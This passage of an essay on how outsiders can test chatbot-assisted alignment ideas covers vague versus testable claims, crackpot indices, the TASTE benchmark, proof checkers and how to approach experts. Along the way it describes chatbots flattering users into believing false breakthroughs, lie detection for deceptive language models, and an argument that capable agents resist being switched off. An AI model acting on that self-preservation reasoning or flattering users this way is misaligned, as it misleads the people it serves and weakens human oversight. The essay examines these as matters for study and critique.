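If the parent thinks it matters that the same few people correct a child for years, they should expect a model trained on 20,000 ratings from ten regular raters to behave better in new situations than one trained on 20,000 ratings from a thousand strangers. The existing method gives no obvious reason to expect this, and some reason to expect the opposite, since ten people share more blind spots than a thousand. The parent may be wrong, but somebody could test this claim.

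### Three passages

The three invented passages below are about as long as the summary of a forum post. The names are only for reference.

*Anchoring*

> Recursive coherence anchoring aligns an AI system by stabilising its value manifold. As the system reflects on its emergent intentions, semantic drift dissolves and ethical resonance becomes self-sustaining.

*Lie detector*

> We trained a small program to read a language model's internal activity while the model processed statements about geography, such as "Lyon is in France". On 1,000 new statements, half of them false, the program told true from false 96 percent of the time. It can therefore detect when a chatbot is lying to its user.

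*Corrections*

> Corrected examples are better than written rules for teaching a chatbot which requests to refuse. If you train one copy of a model on 1,000 bad replies with a person's corrections, and another on the rules that person followed, the first will make fewer mistakes on kinds of request that neither the examples nor the rules cover.

| Question | Anchoring | Lie detector | Corrections |
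|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "The system will keep good values" | A program can sort true statements from false ones, so it can catch lies | Already plain |
| Mechanism | None | Clear for sorting statements, missing for lies | Not given, though a reader can guess one |
| One condition changes | No way to tell | Unclear what happens if the model writes the false statement itself | If the rules came with reasons, the gap would probably shrink |
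| Result that would show it false | None | The program misses lies, but the authors didn't test any | The copy trained on rules does as well or better, but nobody has run the test |
| Nearest existing idea | No way to tell | Earlier programs that sort true and false statements | Existing methods that train models on written rules |
| Different prediction | None | None | Rules will work worse than corrections on unfamiliar requests |

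The anchoring passage is too vague to be false. Its author may still have something specific in mind, so a fair reply is to ask what a programmer should do to the model and what would be different afterwards.

The lie-detector passage is only partly supported. The experiment is real, and 96 percent accuracy is far better than the 50 percent that guessing would give. This is good evidence that the model's internal activity differs between true and false statements about geography. But the experiment did not involve lying, because the model read statements that other people had written. A lying chatbot produces a false statement itself, despite having the information to know it is false.

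The program may be detecting familiarity rather than truth, because "Lyon is in France" resembles many sentences in the model's training data and "Lyon is in Peru" doesn't. A test with "Lyon is not in Peru", which is true but unfamiliar, would help to separate the two. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported a program like the one in the passage in 2023. In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such programs on negated statements and found that they did badly. The passage contains a sound small result, but it doesn't show that the program can detect lies, because nobody tested it on any. The writer could keep the result and drop the last sentence, or repeat the test on a chatbot instructed to deceive.

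The corrections passage has substance, but it may well be wrong. Its plain wording makes the claim easier to check, but no more likely to be true. OpenAI reported in 2024 that teaching models the text of its safety rules, and training them to reason about it, improved their behaviour in situations unlike those in training. That counts somewhat against the passage, though OpenAI made a different comparison. The author should also explain why corrections would work better. One possible reason is that they show how a person weighs two considerations when a rule mentions only one.

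### What surface signs are good for

Moderators don't have nearly enough time to answer six questions about every submission, so people also use quicker signs. eggsyntax's post, the warning that left one outsider feeling crushed, lists signs that someone may have mistaken a chatbot's encouragement for a breakthrough. One sign is that a chatbot confirmed the discovery in a conversation of more than eight turns, or with its memory turned on. Another is that the person hasn't published research in the field. A third is that the theory has new terminology and often uses words such as "recursive", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence". The chatbot may also have told the person that they are brilliant, that they aren't crazy, or that their doubts show how sound the idea is.

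Such lists are older than chatbots. *The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is a partly joking way to score revolutionary theories in physics. Every theory starts at −5. An author gets 10 points for each new term they don't properly define, 10 for claiming to be at the cutting edge of a "paradigm shift", 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo, and 50 for a revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions. A logically inconsistent statement adds only three. In *A Crackpot Index* (2003), the philosopher Greg Restall was pleased that inconsistency added so few points compared with nearly everything else.

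A short, modest paper with one contradiction at its centre would therefore score −2, although its theory can't be true. A correct theory with definite predictions would score 75 if its author left four new terms undefined and compared themselves to Galileo. The index mostly measures how people present a theory, except for the 50 points it gives for making no predictions.

Aaronson wrote his ten signs to help decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. The easiest to check is that the authors didn't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. He thought this alone caught at least 60 percent of wrong breakthroughs, though two leading quantum-computing researchers didn't use it either. Other signs are that the paper cites no previous work, that a "proof" has become "seems to work" by the end, and that the methods look too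 weak for the problem. He compared the last sign to being driven blindfolded for twenty minutes from Boston and then told you are in Beijing, when the Chinese signs you see more likely mean you are in Chinatown.

Even experts disagree about how to apply the signs. A commenter argued that a celebrated and correct 2002 paper, which gave a fast test for prime numbers, had three of them. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in the paper as soon as he read it. He also warned that a correct paper may have some of the signs and a wrong one may have none.

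Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 20 are good, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of the bad posts and 20 percent of the good ones. A moderator who reads at random finds one good post in 50. Among the 212 posts without the sign, 16 are good, or about one in 13, so it makes sense to read those first. But four good posts have the sign, and a moderator who treated it as a refutation would reject them.

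Now suppose chatbots learn to write without the sign, so that it appears in only 30 percent of the bad posts. Of the 702 posts that now lack it, the same 16 are good. That is about one in 44, hardly better than reading at random. Aaronson's first sign has probably already become less useful in this way, because any chatbot can produce TeX on request. An author can also ask a chatbot to remove "recursive" and "coherence" without changing the theory's claims.

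Polished academic writing used to be a mildly good sign, but there is evidence that it no longer is. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from three archives and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used an LLM. They scored writing as more complex if it had longer sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance for papers with those signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

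The method probably missed authors who heavily edited an LLM's text, and the papers were written before July 2024, when models wrote less well. The result doesn't mean that using an LLM makes research worse. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles on health informatics and concluded that LLM-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower quality. eggsyntax took the same view of ideas developed with LLMs, and criticised people who mocked any use of LLMs in science. AI models have since produced important results, which makes that mockery harder to defend.

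Signs based on reasoning should stay reliable for longer than signs based on style. If an argument would also prove something false, it is wrong, however well a chatbot writes it up. But noticing this takes knowledge and time, and readers look for surface signs so that they need less of both.

### A hypothesis, an experiment and some objections

For people who think they have made a breakthrough, eggsyntax recommends stating a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis, designing an experiment that could show it to be false, preregistering what the hypothesis predicts, and then running the experiment. Preregistering means publishing the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting any data. If the experiment would cost too much, eggsyntax suggests reducing the hypothesis to one simple enough to test.

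The parent could apply this advice to the claim about ten regular raters. They would have to say which model to use, what would count as bad behaviour, how many training runs to do and how large a difference they expected. They could start with a small open model and a few hundred ratings. If they promised in advance to report the average of ten runs, they couldn't later report only the best one.

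Another LessWrong user, Charlie Steiner, objected strongly to the advice and thought it the weakest part of the post. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and explain results that other people have already collected. A new theory can be valuable because it makes the same predictions as the old one more simply. A scientist can guess the right causes without any numbers, or propose an experiment and leave others to run it. Steiner also worried that readers would feel the post was using unrealistic standards to shut them out.

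Steiner suggested asking whether authors know the current state of the field and whether they have worked to make their idea useful to other scientists. He thought that for most of these theories, that work would be much like making the idea precise and comparing it with existing data.

eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the advice. Readers whom a chatbot had misled would simply assume that their own theory was one of the exceptions. Many of the theories eggsyntax had read were fuzzy descriptions that couldn't make a definite claim about the world, and some added quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and a number of seconds. Steiner is right about what counts as science, and eggsyntax is probably right about what to tell someone who has only a chatbot's word for a discovery. If that person thinks their theory is an exception, they should at least be able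 to say which kind. Someone who claims a simpler explanation, for example, needs to show the old one and point to what theirs leaves out.

Another reader objected that a testable claim can be worthless. "There are 20 people in this classroom" may be new, and anyone can check it by counting, but nobody needs to know it. eggsyntax replied that importance was too subjective for a short guide. The six questions here don't cover importance either, but DARPA does ask "Who cares?" An author can start to answer that by naming someone who would act differently if the claim were true.

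### Arguments that no experiment can settle

Much of alignment theory concerns systems that nobody has built, so theorists often can't run an experiment that would settle a question. Pure mathematics is similar, and eggsyntax exempted it from the advice to experiment. Readers can still ask whether the author has stated the premises, whether each step of the argument follows, and whether the author has answered the obvious counterexamples.

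Here is a simple argument for self-preservation, one case of instrumental convergence. A capable agent takes the steps its goal requires. Almost any goal requires the agent to keep running until it succeeds. So a capable agent with almost any goal will try to stop people from switching it off.

The conclusion more or less follows from the premises, so the remaining question is whether the premises are true. An agent has little reason to protect itself if it only cares about the next ten seconds or expects an identical copy to finish the job. An agent whose main goal is to obey its operators may have a reason to let them switch it off. A defender could limit the argument to agents that pursue long-term goals of their own and can't rely on a replacement. This narrower argument is harder to dispute, and the disagreement moves to whether companies will build such agents. A defender who ignored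 the counterexamples and repeated the conclusion would have made no progress.

An invalid step is easy to miss when a word changes meaning partway through an argument. Recursive Alignment Theory defines "aligned" as stable, but a reader may still assume that people can trust any aligned system. If the definition replaces the word, the argument becomes that people can trust a system because its goals don't change, which is plainly invalid.

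It also helps to check whether an argument would also prove something false. Someone might claim that AI can never be aligned because nobody can write down all human values. Nobody can write them all down for a babysitter either, but parents still find good ones. The author might answer that a babysitter grew up among people and shares most of their values. That reply is reasonable, and it reveals an unstated premise of the original argument, that an AI system can't learn such values from what people have written and done. The discussion can now turn to that premise, for which there is some evidence.

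Some alignment theorists do much of their work by proposing a training method, trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous system, and then changing the method to prevent that outcome. The story has to be specific, because "it might learn the wrong thing" applies to every method. If they run out of stories, they have shown only that they couldn't think of another one, so it helps to invite people who think differently to try.

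### Answering without a chatbot

A chatbot can answer all six questions about almost any text, including the anchoring passage. It might say that a model should compare each new answer with its earlier ones, and that developers should then retrain it on the answers that agree. This mechanism is specific and testable, but the chatbot just made it up, and many others would fit the passage equally well.

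If the author adopts this mechanism and publishes it, readers should judge the new claim on its merits, whoever thought of it. But the author still won't know whether they understood the original idea. To find out, they need to answer the questions with the chat closed, before looking anything up. Half an hour and a sheet of paper are enough for everything except the search for related work. They can write in whatever language they think in, since nobody else has to read the answers.

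Authors tend to change a condition they have already thought about, so it is better to let a friend choose the change. The friend doesn't need to know the field. After hearing the claim about ten regular raters, the friend might ask what happens if the raters dislike each other, or if one leaves halfway through. If the author doesn't know what the theory implies in either case, they have found a part of it they haven't worked out yet.

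Being able to answer unaided also makes a chatbot more useful afterwards. In September 2025, Aaronson described getting help from GPT-5 with a proof in quantum complexity theory (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its first answer was wrong. He told it how he knew, and after several more attempts it gave him something he could use. He thought such a model could help you get unstuck if you "otherwise know what you're doing". Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but an author who couldn't recognise one can't tell whether a given answer contains one.

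An idea can be right even if the sheet has blank spaces, because people sometimes have a correct hunch long before they can explain it. The blanks give the author a list of things to learn, many of which a chatbot can teach. The author can then close the chat, wait a day, and try the same questions again with a condition that neither the friend nor the chatbot has mentioned.

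## Whether AI models, experts and proof checkers can judge a claim

An author who has answered the questions with the chat closed knows what their claim means, but may still be the only person who believes it. The quickest way to get another opinion is to ask a different AI model, which replies within minutes. Human experts take longer and often don't reply. For a mathematical claim, the author can also use a proof checker such as Lean or Coq.

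### A second opinion from a fresh model

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax asks people who think they have made a discovery to start with a quick check by an AI model. They should open a leading model they have never discussed the idea with, ideally from a new account, or at least with memory and personalisation turned off. They should decide how much weight to give its answer before they see it. Then they attach a document containing the idea and the evidence for it, and paste in a prompt that eggsyntax wrote.

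With this prompt, the model has to write a 200-word summary and then assess whether the project is valid and new and whether its mathematics is correct. The prompt includes the statements that many interesting research projects use LLMs and that some people have been fooled into thinking they were doing research, and the model has to judge which description fits this project better. It also has to consider several hypotheses and give each one a probability. The last task is to write an email to the author, so nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is the author. eggsyntax chose this approach because models often validate work that a user presents as their own.

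A new account also starts without the weeks of encouragement that can come before a verdict, as they did for Allan Brooks. An author who decides how much weight to give the verdict before seeing it will find it harder to trust the model only when it praises the idea. eggsyntax warns against showing a critical answer to the first chatbot, which will probably respond that the critic is wrong. The author can ask the new model how to fix the problems it found, but in a long discussion it may also start encouraging them once their messages reveal what they want to hear.

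In 2025, LessWrong's team commissioned a guide for people who thought their chatbot had woken up. Its author was more pessimistic, and thought that a model's enthusiasm had nothing to do with how good an idea was and that a model would call almost anything coherent "good". Asking a model to be "brutally honest" only made it criticise everything. The author still planned to show the guide to several models, hoping they would catch typos and lazy inferences.

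That plan makes sense because an author can check a specific objection without trusting the model that produced it. For example, the author can look at the third equation to see whether it adds a length to a time, but has no similar way to check a reply that the idea is novel and important. The most useful parts of the reply to eggsyntax's prompt are therefore probably the list of errors and the summary, which shows whether the document made sense to a reader.

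An author can also test whether a model's verdicts depend on quality by giving it the same prompt with ten other documents, five that specialists have accepted and five in which specialists have found a serious mistake. If the model approves of nearly all ten or nearly none, its verdict on the author's own document is worthless. The documents should be more recent than the model's training data, since it might otherwise recognise them. A score of 100 from a model that normally gives 75 to 85 may be meaningful, and one reader of the guide argued that it must be, but the model could be giving its highest scores to confident writing. The ten documents would help to show whether it does.

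### How well models judge safety proposals

Models have improved much since 2025, so the guide's pessimism might be out of date. The most relevant test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Guessing would match the researchers' choice half the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched it 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

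Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three proposals for answering each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from projects that human researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them scored each set alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

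Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons. They got the human figure of 77 percent by checking these preferences against scores from the researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals.

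These were the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences at all levels of confidence matched the other pair's only 53 percent of the time. After the discussions the figure was 49 percent, so talking to one colleague didn't bring people closer to the other two. But the preferences that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, fewer than a fifth of the total, matched 68 percent of the time.

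Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 percent both found it confusing, and in 9 percent one didn't know about earlier work. Closer reading or a literature search could settle most of those disagreements. Rereading the proposal wouldn't settle the 23 percent in which the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, or the 21 percent in which they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

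An outsider should therefore treat one researcher's quick opinion on whether an idea is promising as weak evidence. Researchers may still be able to recognise a mistake. The ten researchers were comparing proposals that a strong model had written and the team had filtered for quality, so most of the proposals presumably made sense. The researchers would probably agree much more often about a flaw such as the undefined Attachment Layer in Familial Value Transmission.

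The comparison with models may not be quite fair either. On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had talked through their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators granted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

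Fable 5's lead over the other models could also be partly luck. With only 92 comparisons, a model that guesses will often score five points above or below 50 percent. If all 19 models had been guessing, the best would be expected to score about 60 percent. Two results suggest that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it did more reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions.

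If those two scores come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 comparisons right. In those, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it better, though they were instructed not to focus on that. When the team removed the question, models' accuracy on these 18 comparisons rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's estimate of which one researchers would prefer by up to 25 percentage points. Someone who uses a model to compare two ideas should ask twice, once in each order, and leave out what they hope the ideas will achieve.

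Newer models haven't clearly done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that the model scored a little below the 50 percent expected by chance, while the other newer models scored near it. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is probably bad luck, but the rerun doesn't support the hope that models that are better at programming or mathematics will automatically be better at choosing safety research.

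### What a favourable verdict is worth

Suppose that 1 claim in 20 is sound, and a judge is right 60 percent of the time about sound and unsound claims alike. Out of 2,000 claims, 100 are sound, and the judge approves 60 of them, along with 760 of the 1,900 unsound claims. Since 60 of the 820 approved claims are sound, the judge's approval raises the chance that a claim is sound from 5 percent to about 7 percent. If the judge is right 77 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 15 percent.

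| Judge | Sound claims approved, out of 100 | Unsound claims approved, out of 1,900 | Chance an approved claim is sound | Chance a rejected claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | none rejected |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | none approved | 5% |
| Right 60% of the time | 60 | 760 | 7% | 3% |
| Right 77% of the time | 77 | 437 | 15% | 2% |
| Right 95% of the time | 95 | 95 | 50% | 0.3% |

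The first two rows are the flattering chatbot and the "brutally honest" one, and the author learns nothing from either. Even if a judge is right 95 percent of the time, a claim it approves has only an even chance of being sound, because unsound claims outnumber sound ones by so much that the judge approves about as many of each.

Several opinions are better evidence than one if they are independent. Eight favourable verdicts from judges who are each right 60 percent of the time would raise the chance that the claim has substance above 50 percent, and so would three from judges who are each right 77 percent of the time. Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because much of their training text is the same.

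The share of claims that are sound before judging matters at least as much as the judge's accuracy. If 1 claim in 4 is sound, approval from the 60 percent accurate judge raises the chance that a claim is sound to 33 percent, and approval from the 77 percent accurate judge raises it to 53 percent. Authors who have stated a mechanism, looked for the nearest existing idea and tried to prove their claim false are probably right more often than 1 time in 20. That work can therefore raise the chance that a claim is sound by more than approval from either judge.

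The 60 and 77 percent come from choosing between pairs, so they can't be applied directly to a verdict on a single claim. A judge could always pick the better of two proposals and still approve every proposal it saw on its own. Baig and colleagues also had models score proposals one at a time, and Fable 5 gave the researchers' favourite the higher score 58 percent of the time. That still tests whether the model ranks proposals correctly, and doesn't show whether a proposal with a score of 4 is any good.

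The test also uses the researchers' preferences as a stand-in for quality, without comparing them with how the projects would have turned out. Forum posts vary much more than the 50 filtered proposals, so a model might be better at sorting them than its TASTE score suggests. The calculation shows that a weak judge's approval is little evidence that a claim is sound when most claims are unsound, but it doesn't measure how well a particular chatbot would judge the parent's theory.

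### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, the quality of an AI model's opinions matters much less, because people can check its proofs. AI models now settle important open problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

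Nine mathematicians can't read everything models now produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (2026), which promotes proof checkers in mathematics.

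A proof checker accepts a line only if a fixed rule allows it to follow from the axioms, the definitions and the lines already proved. If someone writes a plus where the argument needs a minus, a later line will normally fail. The checker applies the same test to a retiree working alone as to a large AI company, however well either explains the proof. For the roughly 325 manuscripts with code, readers can rely on a computer to check the steps of the formal proof. Somebody still has to read the other 400 or so, or translate them into formal language. Three withdrawals after one day reflect only the errors people had found by then, and those manuscripts may contain more.

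The checker also doesn't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. The supposed proof about P and NP whose theorem stated only "True" was an extreme case, and honest mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about differences in Lean that is false in ordinary arithmetic.

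A chatbot could even produce a checked theorem about Familial Value Transmission. Suppose the parent calls a system "aligned" whenever A(t), the result of the chatbot's equation, is above zero. If the chatbot also assumes that bonding and moral resonance together always outweigh value drift, it can prove that the system always stays aligned. Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion only restates the assumption. The parent could truthfully say that a computer had verified the theorem, but nobody would learn anything about families or language models from it.

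A person therefore has to read the definitions, assumptions and final statement, and decide whether they describe the intended problem. This usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof, but the person must know the field. The same person has to decide whether the result matters, because a proof checker can confirm trivial results, such as 317 × 211 = 66,887, as well as theorems that mathematicians have wanted for decades.

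### Alignment problems that come with a score

Few alignment claims can be stated as theorems, but some can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

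This result is compatible with TASTE because agents that can score their results don't need good judgement in advance. They can try a method, see whether the score improves and drop it if it doesn't, so a bad idea wastes only an experiment. In TASTE, a model has to choose between proposals before anyone has run them.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, uses the name "number-go-up tasks" for problems whose results anyone can measure. People can hand such tasks to an AI system they don't fully trust, because they can check the result themselves. They still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. frmsaul also thinks that some problems are hard to turn into such tasks, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Much of conceptual alignment work is about exactly that, and no experiment on a small model of 2026 can fully answer it.

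Even when a failure is measurable, people still need a good way to measure it. If an agent reduced sycophancy only on questions that end in "right?", its score would improve, and somebody would have to notice that questions worded differently still got sycophantic answers.

The parent's theory includes both kinds of claim. An agent could test the claim about ten regular raters, once people had agreed how to score behaviour in new situations. No such score exists for the larger claim that a family is the right model for teaching values to an AI system. An experiment that favoured the ten raters would support only a small part of that larger claim.

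Research outside alignment suggests a similar division of labour. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in published work by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that four computing research communities went on to publish. The proposals fell well short of the communities' taste. Unlike Hall and Myers, the study found that AI had more trouble identifying the concrete approaches that researchers pursued than the general directions. Departing from what a community does isn't always a mistake, so this is stronger evidence about conformity than about quality.

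A chatbot is therefore more useful for planning a test than for deciding whether the idea is worth testing. The parent could ask it how to compare the two groups of raters, then check the plan with someone who has run similar experiments.

### Choosing and approaching an expert

The best person to ask is usually someone who has worked on the nearest existing idea. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies have researchers judge proposals within their own narrow areas. Harry Collins's finding that physicists from neighbouring fields did hardly better than social scientists on questions about gravitational waves supports the same advice. A well-known name in AI may know less about the parent's question than a doctoral student who spent last year comparing groups of raters. The student probably also receives fewer emails, so may be more likely to reply. A commenter on eggsyntax's post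 noted that asking an LLM for related work also turns up people to contact. The author should read those people's papers before writing to them.

eggsyntax recommends running the tests first, then writing the shortest and simplest version of the hypothesis, with links to the data and one sentence on why the result matters. Authors should ask politely for feedback and avoid praising themselves or the idea, since a long explanation of its importance makes scientists less likely to take it seriously. eggsyntax also suggests linking to the fresh model's assessment so that readers can repeat it. That does no harm, but a favourable assessment shouldn't persuade an expert of much. A list of the errors it found and how the author fixed them would be more informative.

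The same commenter thought that authors didn't need to do so much before making contact. In their view, people imagine posting a result and having scientists admire it, when working relationships grow out of many small exchanges. They advised sending a polite email that shows one or two brief pieces of work and asks what to do next. The two pieces of advice suit different requests. Someone who wants an expert to assess a whole theory should have tested it first, but someone with a small factual question can ask it straight away. The parent might write:

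> I'm a parent with no background in machine learning, and I've read your paper on how the choice of raters affects a model. Has anyone compared ten regular raters with a thousand strangers, keeping the total number of ratings the same? I expect the ten would make the model behave better in new situations, but I may well be wrong. If so, the title of the paper that tested it would be enough.

The recipient can answer this in one line without learning what an Attachment Layer is. The question is also about whether something has happened, and researchers are more likely to agree on that than on whether an idea is promising.

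If the expert does give an opinion of the idea, it helps to ask how confident they are, because in TASTE only the strongly confident judgements agreed clearly more often than chance. The author can also ask what the expert would expect the experiment to show. If two experts disagree, the author can check whether they understood the claim the same way before deciding that the field is divided.

Often nobody replies, which is little evidence about whether the idea is good. eggsyntax advises making the message shorter and clearer and trying again. The author can also ask a smaller question or ask someone else. If a reply contains only the title of a paper, the parent can read the paper and find out what happened when somebody tried ten raters.
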